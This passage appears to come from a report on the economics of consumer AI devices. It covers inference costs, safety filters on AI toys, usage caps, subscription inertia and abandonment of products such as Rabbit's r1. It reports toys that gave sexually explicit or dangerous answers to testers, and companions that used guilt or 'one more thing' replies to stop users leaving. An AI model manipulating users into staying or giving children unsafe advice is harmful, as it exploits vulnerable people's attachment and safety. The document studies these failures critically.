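- **Testing.** The audit took weeks at most, so it can't have been very elaborate. But FoloToy had a published list of failures to work from, and it may have fixed those more thoroughly than others that nobody had reported.

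My best guess would put the model and a filter ahead of the rest, but FoloToy may have changed everything at once.

None of these changes need have cost much per conversation.

Alilo's income should also have covered a better safeguard for most children. If a child talks for 11 minutes a day and the bunny costs as much to run as the example speaker, a $4.99 fee leaves Alilo more than $2 a month after it pays for a guard model.

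The budget is tighter for a child who talks for an hour every day. An hour-long conversation has about 106 turns. Checking it costs about 12 cents with a guard that rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and about 1 cent with a guard that reads only the latest exchange. Over a month the difference is more than $3, or about two-thirds of Alilo's fee, although caching would reduce it. The cheaper guard might well miss a conversation that gradually became explicit, so cost could have contributed to the bunny's failures. But nobody outside Alilo knows what kind of filter the bunny has, and the same pattern would appear if its model followed instructions less reliably as a conversation grew longer.

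FoloToy lost its model provider and stopped selling its toys, while OpenAI couldn't find an Alilo account to suspend. This difference may explain why FoloToy's repairs went further, but two companies are too few to be sure.

### Toys that discouraged testers from leaving

Murray and colleagues also told each toy that they had to go. Kumma said goodbye and that it would be there later. Grok sometimes did the same, but at other times expressed disappointment and proposed another activity. In one conversation, Miko 3 said it would be very sad if the researcher left. When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video. The researchers couldn't tell whether the video was meant to keep children playing. Common Sense Media found that Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a tester ignored it.

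A maker concerned mainly about inference costs would let a child end the conversation, because every further exchange costs money. In some cases, subscriptions better explain why a toy tries to keep a child talking after the child says goodbye. Miko 3 displayed suggestions after each exchange, some of which led to videos that require a $14.99-a-month plan, and a child who wants those videos may persuade a parent to pay. If a toy has no subscription, its language model may simply be following instructions to be a friendly companion.

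Curio's rocket, Grok, is also expensive to run because it listens whenever it is on. It surprised the researchers by joining in a conversation nearby. At the earlier list price, transcribing four hours of household speech a day would cost about a third of Grok's purchase price every month. Kumma records only while the user holds down a button in its paw, a design that would have been cheaper for Grok and better for privacy.

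### Cost compared with haste, inexperience and weak checks

Kumma and Grok cost the same in 2025, and both probably used OpenAI's models, yet only Kumma became sexually explicit. Curio, which makes Grok, had put more work into the product around the model. A Curio spokeswoman told Education Week, for *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026), that the company had worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety. The work didn't prevent every failure, since Common Sense Media criticised Grem, another Curio toy.

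Some of the unsafe answers also cost more than safe ones would have. A one-minute list of places to find knives costs about 12 times as much to speak as a five-second suggestion to ask a grown-up. A maker trying to save on inference would have had the toy give the shorter answer.

Several makers had safeguards that failed for reasons that have little to do with inference. FoloToy let the researchers use its Kumma bear without first getting a parent's consent, and the toy's setup used an insecure wireless connection. Miko's weekly report to parents showed 19 minutes of use when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. Miko also sold a daily time limit as part of its subscription, which would have saved the company money if it had worked. When the researchers set the limit to 30 minutes, the robot kept going because the limit applied only to part of the phone app.

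Haste and inexperience explain this combination of faults better than inference costs do. The market is crowded, with more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone, and a company that misses Christmas may not get another chance. The tests can't show whether a company was in a hurry or didn't know what to check, because either could lead it to sell a bear that nobody had talked to for an hour.

The fixed cost of testing is a weak excuse for failures this easy to find, though a better one than the cost of inference. Paying people $50 an hour to hold a hundred hour-long conversations with a toy would cost $5,000, plus about $47 for inference. That is roughly 50 cents a toy for a company that sells 10,000. These conversations would probably have exposed Kumma's problems before PIRG did, though they wouldn't amount to a full safety programme.

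Weak checks by providers help explain how the toys reached children. If OpenAI had asked FoloToy for test results before granting access, the inexperienced company would have had to run tests or find another model. But such a check would have cost OpenAI money, and a provider with huge numbers of developers as customers has a reason to keep sign-up quick and automatic. Both the provider's savings on staff and the toy maker's savings on models may therefore have affected safety.

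These conclusions come from tests of a few toys by adults who were trying to make them fail. Adults can lead a conversation towards sex in ways that a five-year-old wouldn't, although a five-year-old might easily ask where the matches are. A toy can also look safer than it is if testers hold only a few conversations with it. If a toy fails in one conversation out of 20, ten test conversations will all go well about 60% of the time.

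No test has systematically changed the model while keeping the toy the same. Murray and colleagues came close when they switched Kumma to Mistral Large and asked how to light a match. The toy gave especially detailed instructions, but that was one question. Since owners could choose Kumma's model on a website, a tester could have run the same conversations many times with a cheap model and an expensive one. FoloToy could also have repeated them with and without a filter, to show whether money did more good when spent on the model or on the filter.

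The cheapest toys would be the most useful to test. The toys PIRG tested that had published prices cost between $97 and $199, but the campaigners who wrote to Amazon in November 2026 found AI toys there for as little as $29. If a child talked to a $29 toy for 11 minutes a day, inference alone would cost $29 in under 11 months. A maker selling at that price without a subscription has far more reason to economise on its model and safeguards than FoloToy or Curio did.

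## Do limits on use save money, protect users, or both?

A company that loses money on its heaviest users can cap their use instead of giving everyone a weaker model. A cap can also look like a safety feature, because long hours with an AI companion may be bad for some people. Whether the same cap can both save money and protect users depends on who reaches it and what happens to them then.

### What makers limit

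The most common cap is a monthly allowance. Plaud includes 300 free minutes of transcription a month with each of its recorders. Its Pro plan allows 1,200 minutes a month, and its Unlimited plan allows up to 24 hours a day. Every plan has the same AI features, and unused minutes expire at the end of the month. At OpenAI's list price for transcribing finished recordings, the free allowance would cost Plaud up to $1.35 a month. The Pro allowance would cost up to $5.40, and Plaud's *Frontier AI Models* lists that plan at $8.33 a month. A user who recorded around the clock would cost Plaud $194 a month on the Unlimited plan, which sells for $20.

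Limitless, which made a pendant that records and summarises its wearer's conversations, gave the clearest explanation of why a maker sets a cap. In January 2025 it announced a free plan with 1,200 minutes a month, a $19 plan with 6,000 and an unlimited plan at $39. Limitless' *All Announcements* (2025) explains that "people use Pendant so much that it would likely lose us money". Inference cost therefore directly shaped the product's price and allowance, but the announcement doesn't mention weaker models or safeguards. According to Liou's *Pricing & Plans*, the company counted only minutes in which somebody was speaking, and deleting a recording did not restore any minutes. That makes sense for a cap based on cost, since the company had already paid for the transcription.

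Meta bought Limitless in December 2025. Limitless stopped selling the pendant, dropped the subscription and gave existing owners the unlimited plan free. Limitless had needed the cap to stay solvent as a startup, but Meta was much richer and had a fixed number of pendants to support, so the cap was evidently not worth keeping.

Omi's limited plan allows 1,200 minutes of listening a month. According to Mohsin's *Plans and limits*, the wearable can still record after that, but the AI features may be restricted until the next month. *Subscription Tiers*, a buyer's post on Omi's feedback board, mentions only 600 "premium" minutes, so the allowance may have shrunk since. Omi also planned to offer unlimited minutes to owners who let outside companies train AI on their data, which would reduce the privacy of those owners and of anyone who talks near them.

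OpenAI's voice service for ChatGPT, which isn't a device but is used much like a talking speaker, has several other kinds of cap. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, Plus subscribers get three hours in any 24, those on the $100 plan get 15 hours, and those on the $200 plan get unlimited time. Subscribers to the cheaper Go plan get three hours with a smaller model. A call can also end when it reaches a maximum length or when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context.

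Some caps switch the user to a weaker model partway through a chat. In mid-2026, OpenAI let Plus and Go subscribers send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, then moved their chats to a mini version until the limit reset. Voice worked similarly until September, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Plus and Pro subscribers would no longer drop to the mini voice model after reaching a limit.

Limits on text have loosened more than limits on voice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* now says everyday text messages are unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse, while free voice remains limited. This fits the costs of the example speaker, where speech accounts for nearly all of the bill. But free users get a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, while most paying customers get GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

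A maker can also limit memory, as Friend does when it charges to keep memories beyond 30 days.

### How much a cap saves

Suppose 100 people own the example speaker, of whom 60 are light users, 30 are moderate and 10 are heavy. With the small language model and caching, serving them costs the maker $359 a month, and the heavy users account for two-thirds of that. A cap of 30 minutes a day would save $169 a month, nearly half the bill. All of the saving would come from the heavy users, because nobody else talks for that long.

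Lowering the cap to 10 minutes would save only another $56 and would interrupt 40 owners a day instead of 10. A maker that wants to save money without annoying most customers will therefore set the cap just above ordinary use, as recorder makers seem to do.

The next table shows what different caps save each month on one heavy owner, who talks for 1 hour 42 minutes a day.

| Cap | Small main model | Top main model |
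|---|---|---|
| Device stops after 30 minutes a day | $17 | $38 |
| Device switches to the small model after 30 minutes a day | nothing | $21 |
| Device starts a fresh conversation every 20 turns | $0.09 | $3 |
| Device stops using 5,000 tokens of stored memories | $0.32 | $15 |

With a small model, only the cap on minutes saves much money, because it is the only limit that reduces the amount of speech. Limiting the length of each conversation saves almost nothing if the owner starts another one straight away. Shortening memory saves a worthwhile amount only with an expensive model. If a maker uses a small model and still deletes the device's memories of its owners, it can't be doing so mainly to save on inference. It may want to protect owners' privacy or sell them a longer memory.

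Generous caps are affordable because few people come near them. At OpenAI's price of 5 cents a minute for live voice, a subscriber who used all 15 hours allowed each day on the $100 plan would use up the monthly fee in less than three days.

### Is heavy use harmful?

If long use makes people lonelier or more dependent, a cap on minutes might protect the same heavy users who cost the most to serve. The best-known trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

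Even allowing for how they scored at the start, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less with other people. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how long each person used the chatbot. Someone may talk to a chatbot more because they are having a lonely month, and cutting it off would then leave them just as lonely.

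The evidence on voice is a little stronger, because the researchers did assign the voices at random. For the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The estimated differences were 0.03 to 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.07 to 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. The advantage faded among people who talked for longer. The comparison also isn't purely random, because it adjusts for minutes of use, which the voices affected. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one.

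The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the maximum was under 28, so a 30-minute cap would have affected hardly anyone. The heavy user in the speaker example talks for nearly four times as long as the trial's heaviest user did.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing a cap. The researchers randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block them. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person.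 Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. The researchers found no effect on mood or broader well-being.

This is evidence that using AI less can slightly reduce loneliness, but it gives little support for a cap aimed at heavy users. The benefit was no larger for people who normally spent more time on ChatGPT each day. It was larger for people who had been using it for longer overall, and a cap on minutes wouldn't single out these people. Participants also used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, were willing to give it up for $40 a week, and lost access completely. A pendant owner who can still talk to a companion for half an hour a day might respond quite differently.

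How a companion behaves may matter more than how long people talk to it. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it either warmer and more relationship-seeking or cooler and more formal. People given the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. The conversations were far too short to trigger a cost-based cap.

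Kirk and colleagues also randomly gave only some of the models access to earlier chats. Access mostly made no difference to attachment or well-being, so a maker can't assume that shortening a companion's memory will stop people from becoming attached.

Evidence about dedicated companions is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of this design with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks later. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, twice about a year apart and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being and less contact with people. That study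 couldn't rule out other causes, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

Research on AI devices in people's homes is only getting started. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes one project, still in its early stages, that is placing Amazon Echo Dots connected to a language model in the apartments of older adults in assisted living. Until such studies have results, the safety case for any particular time limit, such as 30 minutes or two hours, rests mostly on judgement.

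### Why some companions resist a goodbye

Some companies try to prolong use rather than limit it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 trials with each of six apps, an AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a refusal to let the user leave. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did.

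The researchers then tried the same tactics on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. People stayed out of curiosity, and also out of anger when the replies were pushier, but not out of enjoyment. In a sample of people who wrote back after any of these tactics, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

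An app that shows advertisements can earn money from those extra seconds, and one that sells upgrades gets another chance to sell one. A maker that sold a device for a single payment only loses money on the extra time. A maker that charges a flat fee gains only if the delay keeps people subscribed. On the example speaker with the small model, one such delay a day would cost 32 cents a month. The maker would recover a year of that cost if the tactic kept a middling owner on a $10 plan for about 16 days longer. A flat fee therefore weakens the motive to delay people but doesn't remove it. The toys that discouraged testers from leaving show that this behaviour isn't limited to apps.

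How an app makes money explains only part of the pattern, though. Of the three apps that carried advertisements, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation of the five studied, at 59% and 57%, but Chai had the lowest, at 13.5%. A companion may also act clingy simply because its model is imitating a needy character.

The tactic can also backfire. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that needy and controlling replies made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, though it kept people talking most effectively. A company that relies on complaints to find manipulative behaviour would probably miss that reply.

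### How a cap can hurt the person it interrupts

Users are most likely to reach a cap on minutes during a long conversation, and some conversations run long because the user is in trouble. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Voice lists no exception for users in distress, although it says they can continue in text. A speaker or plush toy has no keyboard, so it would just stop responding.

Monthly allowances can be worse for a dependent owner than daily ones. If the heavy user of the example speaker had 1,200 minutes a month, the allowance would run out on the twelfth day, and the companion would be silent for more than two weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week of their trial, when participants were about to lose daily access.

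Switching to a weaker model at a usage cap creates a different problem, because the switch comes late in a conversation, when models already handle distress less well. Starting a fresh conversation or deleting old memories can lose the warning signs altogether, unless the maker keeps a short safety note, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Such a note adds perhaps a few dozen tokens a turn.

Caps can also put pressure on emotionally attached users to pay. *Beyond Chat* (2025) raises the concern that users of companions may become emotionally or financially invested in premium features. Selling an extra 600 minutes to a lawyer with a recorder is ordinary business, but it is harder to defend a companion that stops mid-conversation with a grieving widower and offers to continue for $5. That offer works better the more attached the owner is, so a maker with such a cap profits from encouraging attachment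 and then interrupting conversations.

Some people also depend on talking devices for practical reasons. A medical student with ADHD wrote in *Voice Chat Limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that speaking to ChatGPT made it easier to concentrate on complex material, but that a limit kept interrupting and its rules were hard to find. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) found that carers and professionals particularly valued conversation limits and prompts to take a break for people with cognitive impairments, but that the users themselves did not always welcome them. One participant said, "Sometimes I keep talking to it, and I don't want to stop." This could support a limit, or it could just mean that the participant enjoyed the conversation.

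### Designing a cap for cost or for safety

A maker that set out to protect people would design a cap quite differently from one that set out to save money:

| | Cap designed for cost | Cap designed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Minutes of speech or tokens in a month | Time at one sitting, use late at night, the owner's age, signs of distress or of withdrawing from other people |
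| Whom it covers | Owners on cheaper plans | Every owner at risk, including those who pay most |
| What happens at the limit | The device stops, uses a weaker model or offers more time for sale | The device gives notice, brings the conversation to a close and suggests a person to talk to or something else to do |
| When it makes exceptions | When the owner pays | In an emergency, when the owner is in distress, or when the owner needs the device because of a disability |

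A simple way to tell cost-saving limits from protective ones is to check whether users can pay to raise or remove them. Plaud, Limitless and OpenAI all sold plans with far more time or no limit at all, so their caps are mainly about cost. Charging for transcription this way is reasonable and doesn't make the products unsafe. But a company can't credibly say a two-hour limit protects lonely users if it lifts the limit for $20 a month.

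A safety cap also costs money to run. Counting minutes is almost free, but recognising distress takes a guard model or something like it, and the device has to keep a record of its owner's habits. Some laws now require a gentler option, a reminder to take a break. It leaves the decision to the owner, so it saves the maker money only if people follow it.

A cap could both save money and protect users if it made exceptions. Suppose the maker with 100 owners keeps its 30-minute limit but lets a conversation continue for up to an hour, on the top model, whenever the guard detects distress. Each exception costs about a dollar. Five a month would use up 3% of the $169 the cap saves, and even 50, most of them false alarms, would use up less than a third. The guard would still miss some people in trouble. Some owners would also learn that mentioning despair gets them more time, but the maker could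 afford to grant it to them fairly often.

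## Do makers profit when owners stop using the device?

A maker has less need for a usage cap if many owners lose interest on their own. An owner who leaves a pendant in a drawer costs the maker nothing in inference and may keep paying for the device. Shops, gyms and newspapers earned money from unused purchases long before AI devices existed, and economists have measured how much some of them earn this way.

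### Gift cards and the accounts

Gift cards are the textbook case of breakage. A shop that sells a $50 card owes the holder $50 of goods, so it records a debt rather than a sale. Some holders lose the card or leave a few dollars on it. Under US accounting rules, a shop that can predict the unspent share from experience counts it as revenue gradually, in proportion to what customers spend. Suppose a shop sells $100,000 of cards and expects 10% of the money to go unspent. Once customers have spent $45,000, half of the expected $90,000, the shop books that $45,000 plus half of the $10,000 expected breakage, or $50,000 in all. A shop that can't predict the unspent share reliably can't count it as revenue until there is hardly any chance that the holders will use the cards. Some US states claim unspent balances as unclaimed property, in which case the shop can't keep them.

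Unused subscriptions are harder to see in a company's accounts because the company records each month's fee as revenue for providing access, whether or not the customer uses it. A pendant maker's subscription revenue is therefore the same whether customers use their pendants all day or not at all, and only its server bill changes.

A maker that includes AI in the price of the device may have to spread part of that price, in its accounts, over the time it expects to provide the service. Apple does this with part of the price of an iPhone, to cover services such as Siri. The maker of a pendant would also need to estimate how long it will serve each owner. That estimate is ordinary bookkeeping and doesn't show that the maker wants owners to stop using the device.

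### How long people pay for what they don't use

The best-known study of unused subscriptions, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006), used club records of every visit to follow 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Two of the clubs offered a monthly membership that renewed automatically, an annual one that expired, and a ten-visit pass for $100. Members who chose a monthly contract at over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit instead of $10 with the pass. Four-fifths of them would have saved money by paying per visit. The average loss was about $600 out of $1,400 paid to the club.

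Members predicted that they would go to the gym 9.5 times a month but actually went about four times, so they weren't simply paying extra for convenience. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their membership, which cost them about $160 at $70 a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence, since people overestimate both how often they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel. Someone who buys a pendant in January to organise their life could easily make both mistakes.

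Still, a gym member who stays at home may value being able to go. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) addresses this problem by looking at what happens when a subscriber's payment card expires or is lost. A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing, but after a card is replaced, it usually ends unless the customer enters the new card's details. If all subscribers wanted what they were paying for, few would drop out at that point.

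Across ten large US subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, about 8% of the original subscribers left each month around a card replacement, compared with 2% in other months. The same accounts' spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely after the replacement, which suggests that people hadn't just moved their spending to another card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated that subscribers had, on average, an 18% chance of thinking about whether to cancel in any given month. The chance ranged from about 4% to 50% across the ten services. Inattention raised the companies' revenue by 87% on average, compared with revenue from fully attentive subscribers. The increase was 14% for one service and 230% for another. The data fit almost as well under the assumption that people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, which gives an average increase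 of 120%.

If someone who no longer wants a subscription has an 18% chance of cancelling it each month, they make about four and a half more payments, on average, before they cancel.

### Customers who expect to forget

These revenue estimates hold the set of original subscribers fixed, but people who know they are forgetful might refuse to sign up. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this with 1.4 million readers who had reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. The researchers randomly offered each reader a trial that either turned into a full-price subscription unless the reader cancelled, or ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. All of them required readers to give the same information.

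The offer of automatic renewal put readers off, and 35% fewer took any subscription during the promotion. The newspaper still gained at first, because many people didn't cancel. Just after the trials ended, subscription rates were 20% to 38% higher in the groups offered automatic renewal, but the extra subscribers hardly read the paper. After about a year, these groups had lower subscription rates than the others, and over 20 months 23% fewer people in them ever subscribed.

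Miller and colleagues estimate that 35% to 55% of readers cancel when they want to. The rest have an 81% to 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they don't want, which is close to what Einav and colleagues found. But 83% to 92% of these forgetful readers know they are likely to forget, so only about 4% to 11% of all readers would forget to cancel without expecting to.

A company can easily miss this in its own figures. Among readers who took a trial, those with automatic renewal were 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month. A manager who looked only at those readers would think the policy was a great success, because the data would leave out everyone it had deterred from taking a trial.

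Newspaper readers risked a few weeks' fees, but the buyer of an AI pendant also has to pay for the pendant, so wary customers may be even harder to persuade. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a device.

### What a forgotten subscription is worth to a device maker

When a maker charges a flat fee, it earns the most from owners who pay but don't use the device. If the example speaker costs $10 a month and uses the small language model, the maker keeps $7.35 after inference from a moderate user and the full $10 from an owner who never uses it. Inference for a heavy user costs the maker $14 more than the fee.

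However, idle owners eventually cancel. A middling owner who loses interest after six months and then makes four and a half more payments brings in about $89, compared with $176 from one who keeps talking for two years. The maker should therefore want middling owners to stay interested, even though each month of use costs it money. It is only better off losing owners who talk so much that the fee doesn't cover their use. A heavy owner costs it $335 over two years, but $39 if they lose interest after six months and take equally long to cancel.

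### US rules on cancelling

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects.

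The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still requires companies that sell self-renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Some states require more. Since July 2025, California has required companies to let people cancel by the same means they used to sign up, and to send a yearly reminder of the charge and how to end it.

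In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims under the 2010 law that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), a study of hard-to-cancel subscriptions in several countries, mentions leaked documents suggesting that Amazon had deliberately made cancelling Prime long and difficult. Prime was mainly a delivery and entertainment service at the time, so this is weak evidence of how Amazon treats people who stop using Alexa. But Alexa+ now comes with Prime, and someone who stops using the speaker may keep paying for the membership.

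These rules help people who have decided to leave more than people who have forgotten that they are paying. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers actively choose to continue every six months would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue. A device maker could do something gentler without waiting for a law. Its servers record when each owner last spoke to the device, so it could pause the fee after 60 days without use and restart it when the owner comes back. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that promising this might even bring in more customers.

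### The break-even for a device sold once

A maker that charges only for the device has no later payments to lose, so it saves money as soon as an owner stops. Let M be the margin it keeps on each sale and c the monthly inference cost of an owner who is still using the device. Suppose that a share q of the remaining owners stops each month. For every device sold, one is in use in the first month, 1 − q in the second, (1 − q)² in the third, and so on. These add up to an average of 1/q months of use. Inference then costs c/q per device, and the maker breaks even when

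q = c/M.

If a maker earns a margin of $60 on each device and spends $5 a month to run it, the maker breaks even when about 8.3% of remaining owners stop using the device each month, which works out to an average of 12 months of use.

| Owners who stop each month | Average use | Inference per device | Profit per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 months | $167 | −$107 |
| 6.5% | 15 months | $77 | −$17 |
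| 8.3% | 12 months | $60 | $0 |
| 15% | 7 months | $33 | $27 |
| 25% | 4 months | $20 | $40 |

Staff, testing and advertising also have to come out of the profit, so the maker really needs owners to leave faster than this.

The break-even rate depends on which model the maker chooses. Suppose it sells the example speaker outright with a margin of $70. With the small language model, a middling owner costs $2.65 a month, and the maker breaks even if 3.8% of owners stop using the speaker each month. Adding the guard model raises the break-even rate only to 4.0%, while the top model brings it to 8.0%. A maker that uses the top model therefore needs owners to stop about twice as fast to break even, which conflicts with its aim of making a device people like.

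### How fast do owners stop?

Fitness trackers and smartwatches are a rough comparison. The consultancy Endeavour Partners reported in 2014 that a third of Americans who had owned a wearable stopped using it within six months. If they stopped at a steady rate, that is about 6.5% a month. At that rate, the maker in the example with a $60 margin and a $5 monthly cost would lose $17 on each device. It would break even if about 41% of owners stopped in the first six months. In a 2016 survey by Gartner, a research firm, 30% of fitness-tracker owners and 29% of smartwatch owners had stopped using their devices because they were bored with them, didn't find them useful, or had broken them. That survey doesn't give a monthly rate because the owners had bought their devices at different times.

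Both surveys are old, and a step counter isn't much like an AI companion. People may abandon a disappointing AI gadget sooner, or keep a companion for years. Most public data on the use of AI devices comes from founders talking to journalists. Friend's founder cited 238 messages a day, which indicates active use, but the figure may have left out people who had already stopped.

### Rabbit's r1

The r1, a handheld assistant, is the best case for studying abandonment. The startup Rabbit launched it in 2024 for $199 with no subscription. The reviews were terrible. Engadget's reviewer called it "a $199 AI toy that fails at almost everything", and a critical video drew nearly 9 million views, according to Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc*.

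People soon asked how Rabbit could afford to run the r1. *The Rabbit R1 Pricing Myth* (2024), a blog post from the month after the launch, pointed out that the device sends its queries to the cloud and argued that the lack of a subscription could only be temporary. In *Ask HN*, a discussion on a forum for programmers, one person guessed that the margin on the hardware would pay for inference until Rabbit was popular enough to charge more, and another suspected that most r1s would end up as paperweights.

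In September 2024 Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, reportedly said in an interview that about 5,000 of the r1's roughly 100,000 buyers, or 5%, used it each day. This is weak evidence of how many owners abandoned the device, because it was a passing remark rather than published usage data, and a daily count misses many people who use the r1 only once a week.

Two years later, Lyu said Rabbit had shipped over 100,000 r1s, fewer than 5% had been returned, and the gross margin on the hardware was about 45% to 50%, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). At $199 each, 100,000 devices would have earned Rabbit a gross profit of $9 million to $10 million. If every owner cost as much as the middling owner of the example speaker, inference would cost $265,000 a month and use up that profit in about three years. If only 5,000 owners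 cost that much and the rest cost nothing, inference would cost about $13,000 a month and the profit would last about 60 years.

So low use could easily explain how Rabbit kept its promise of free AI. But with so few active owners, inference would have been a small part of Rabbit's costs. If each of the company's 15 employees cost $10,000 a month, together they would cost 11 times as much as the inference.

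Rabbit also worked hard to get people to use the r1 again, which would make little sense if its business depended on their staying away. It had released more than 20 updates by November 2024, according to Fortune (2024). About a year later, Lyu told Engadget that he wanted "to ask people for a second chance", and in September 2026 he said that Rabbit had released about 50 updates in the previous year and a half. Each update cost money to develop, and any owner who returned would add to Rabbit's costs.

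Rabbit did run short of money. Regulations blocked a planned launch in India in 2025, and some employees went on strike, saying Rabbit hadn't paid them for months. Lyu says the company has since raised more funds and is stable. Rabbit had also begun to sell software, including an "intern" service that carries out complex tasks and launched at about $70 to $100 a month. It stressed that the r1 would stay free of subscriptions. In September 2026 it introduced OS3, a system that works across a person's computers and phone. TechSpot reported that OS3 had no monthly fee but that users had to bring their own access to a model, so they paid for inference directly. By late November, Rabbit's website also offered plans from $20 a month, with Rabbit supplying the model.

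Rabbit no longer makes the r1 but is selling the remaining stock. On 1 December 2026, Rabbit still advertised "unlimited AI at no extra cost" on the device's page. The blogger was therefore wrong about the r1's price, at least for its first two and a half years, but right that the company would have to find other income.

### Where the comparison with gyms fails

A device maker can't rely on the conditions that can help a gym with many absent members do well for years. Most of a gym's costs are fixed, absent members leave room for others, and many new members join each January.

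If an owner stops using a pendant after three weeks but doesn't return it, the maker keeps most of its $60 margin. If the owner returns it, the maker has to refund the full price and pay for shipping, and gets back a used pendant. Rabbit's return rate was low, but Humane, which made a rival AI pin, had so many returns that they became a problem.

Abandonment also reduces new sales, because people who have given up on a gadget don't recommend it. In the break-even example, an owner who stops a year early saves the maker $60 in inference. If that owner deters just one potential buyer, the lost $60 margin cancels the saving. Reputation matters to gyms too, but gym members tend to blame themselves for not exercising, while the owner of a pendant that doesn't work will blame the product.

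Finally, early abandonment can make a device look profitable when it isn't, because the owners who stay may be the most expensive ones. Suppose a maker sells 100 devices and earns $60 on each before paying for inference. Ninety of the buyers are casual users who cost $5 a month, and 20% of those remaining stop each month. The other ten are attached to the device and cost $15 a month, and only 2% of those remaining stop each month. About 18% of all owners stop in the first month. If the maker put that rate into the formula, it would expect to spend $33 per device on inference and make a profit of $27. But casual users stay for an average of five months and attached users for 50, so the maker spends $97.50 per device and loses $37.50.

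No public evidence shows that Rabbit, Friend or Limitless planned for owners to lose interest. Limitless responded to costly heavy use by charging for it, and the forum posts about paperweights were guesses. An internal forecast in which the price covers costs only if most owners quit would be evidence of such a plan, as would a decision not to fix a fault because the fix would bring owners back. Makers would have little reason to publish either, so some may have made such plans privately. But a startup that needs good reviews and new investors usually has more to gain from people using its product.

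### What abandonment does to safety

An unused device can't give anyone dangerous advice. If most children who get a talking bear for Christmas lose interest by February, the bear has much less time to tell them something dangerous, such as where to find matches. Its maker may do less total harm than the maker of a slightly safer bear that children use for years.

In the example with 100 buyers, about 14 still use the device after a year. Eight of them are attached owners, who account for nearly four-fifths of the inference bill and so for most of the conversation. They are also the most likely to have long conversations, in which safeguards are weaker, and to be upset if the companion changes or disappears.

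A maker that sold the device for a single payment earns nothing more from these owners. Suppose it sold 10,000 devices and changes the language model a year later, when only 14% of owners still use the device. Repeating the earlier example's $300,000 testing programme then costs $214 for each person it protects, instead of $30. New sales could pay for the testing, but a device that most buyers have abandoned probably isn't selling well.

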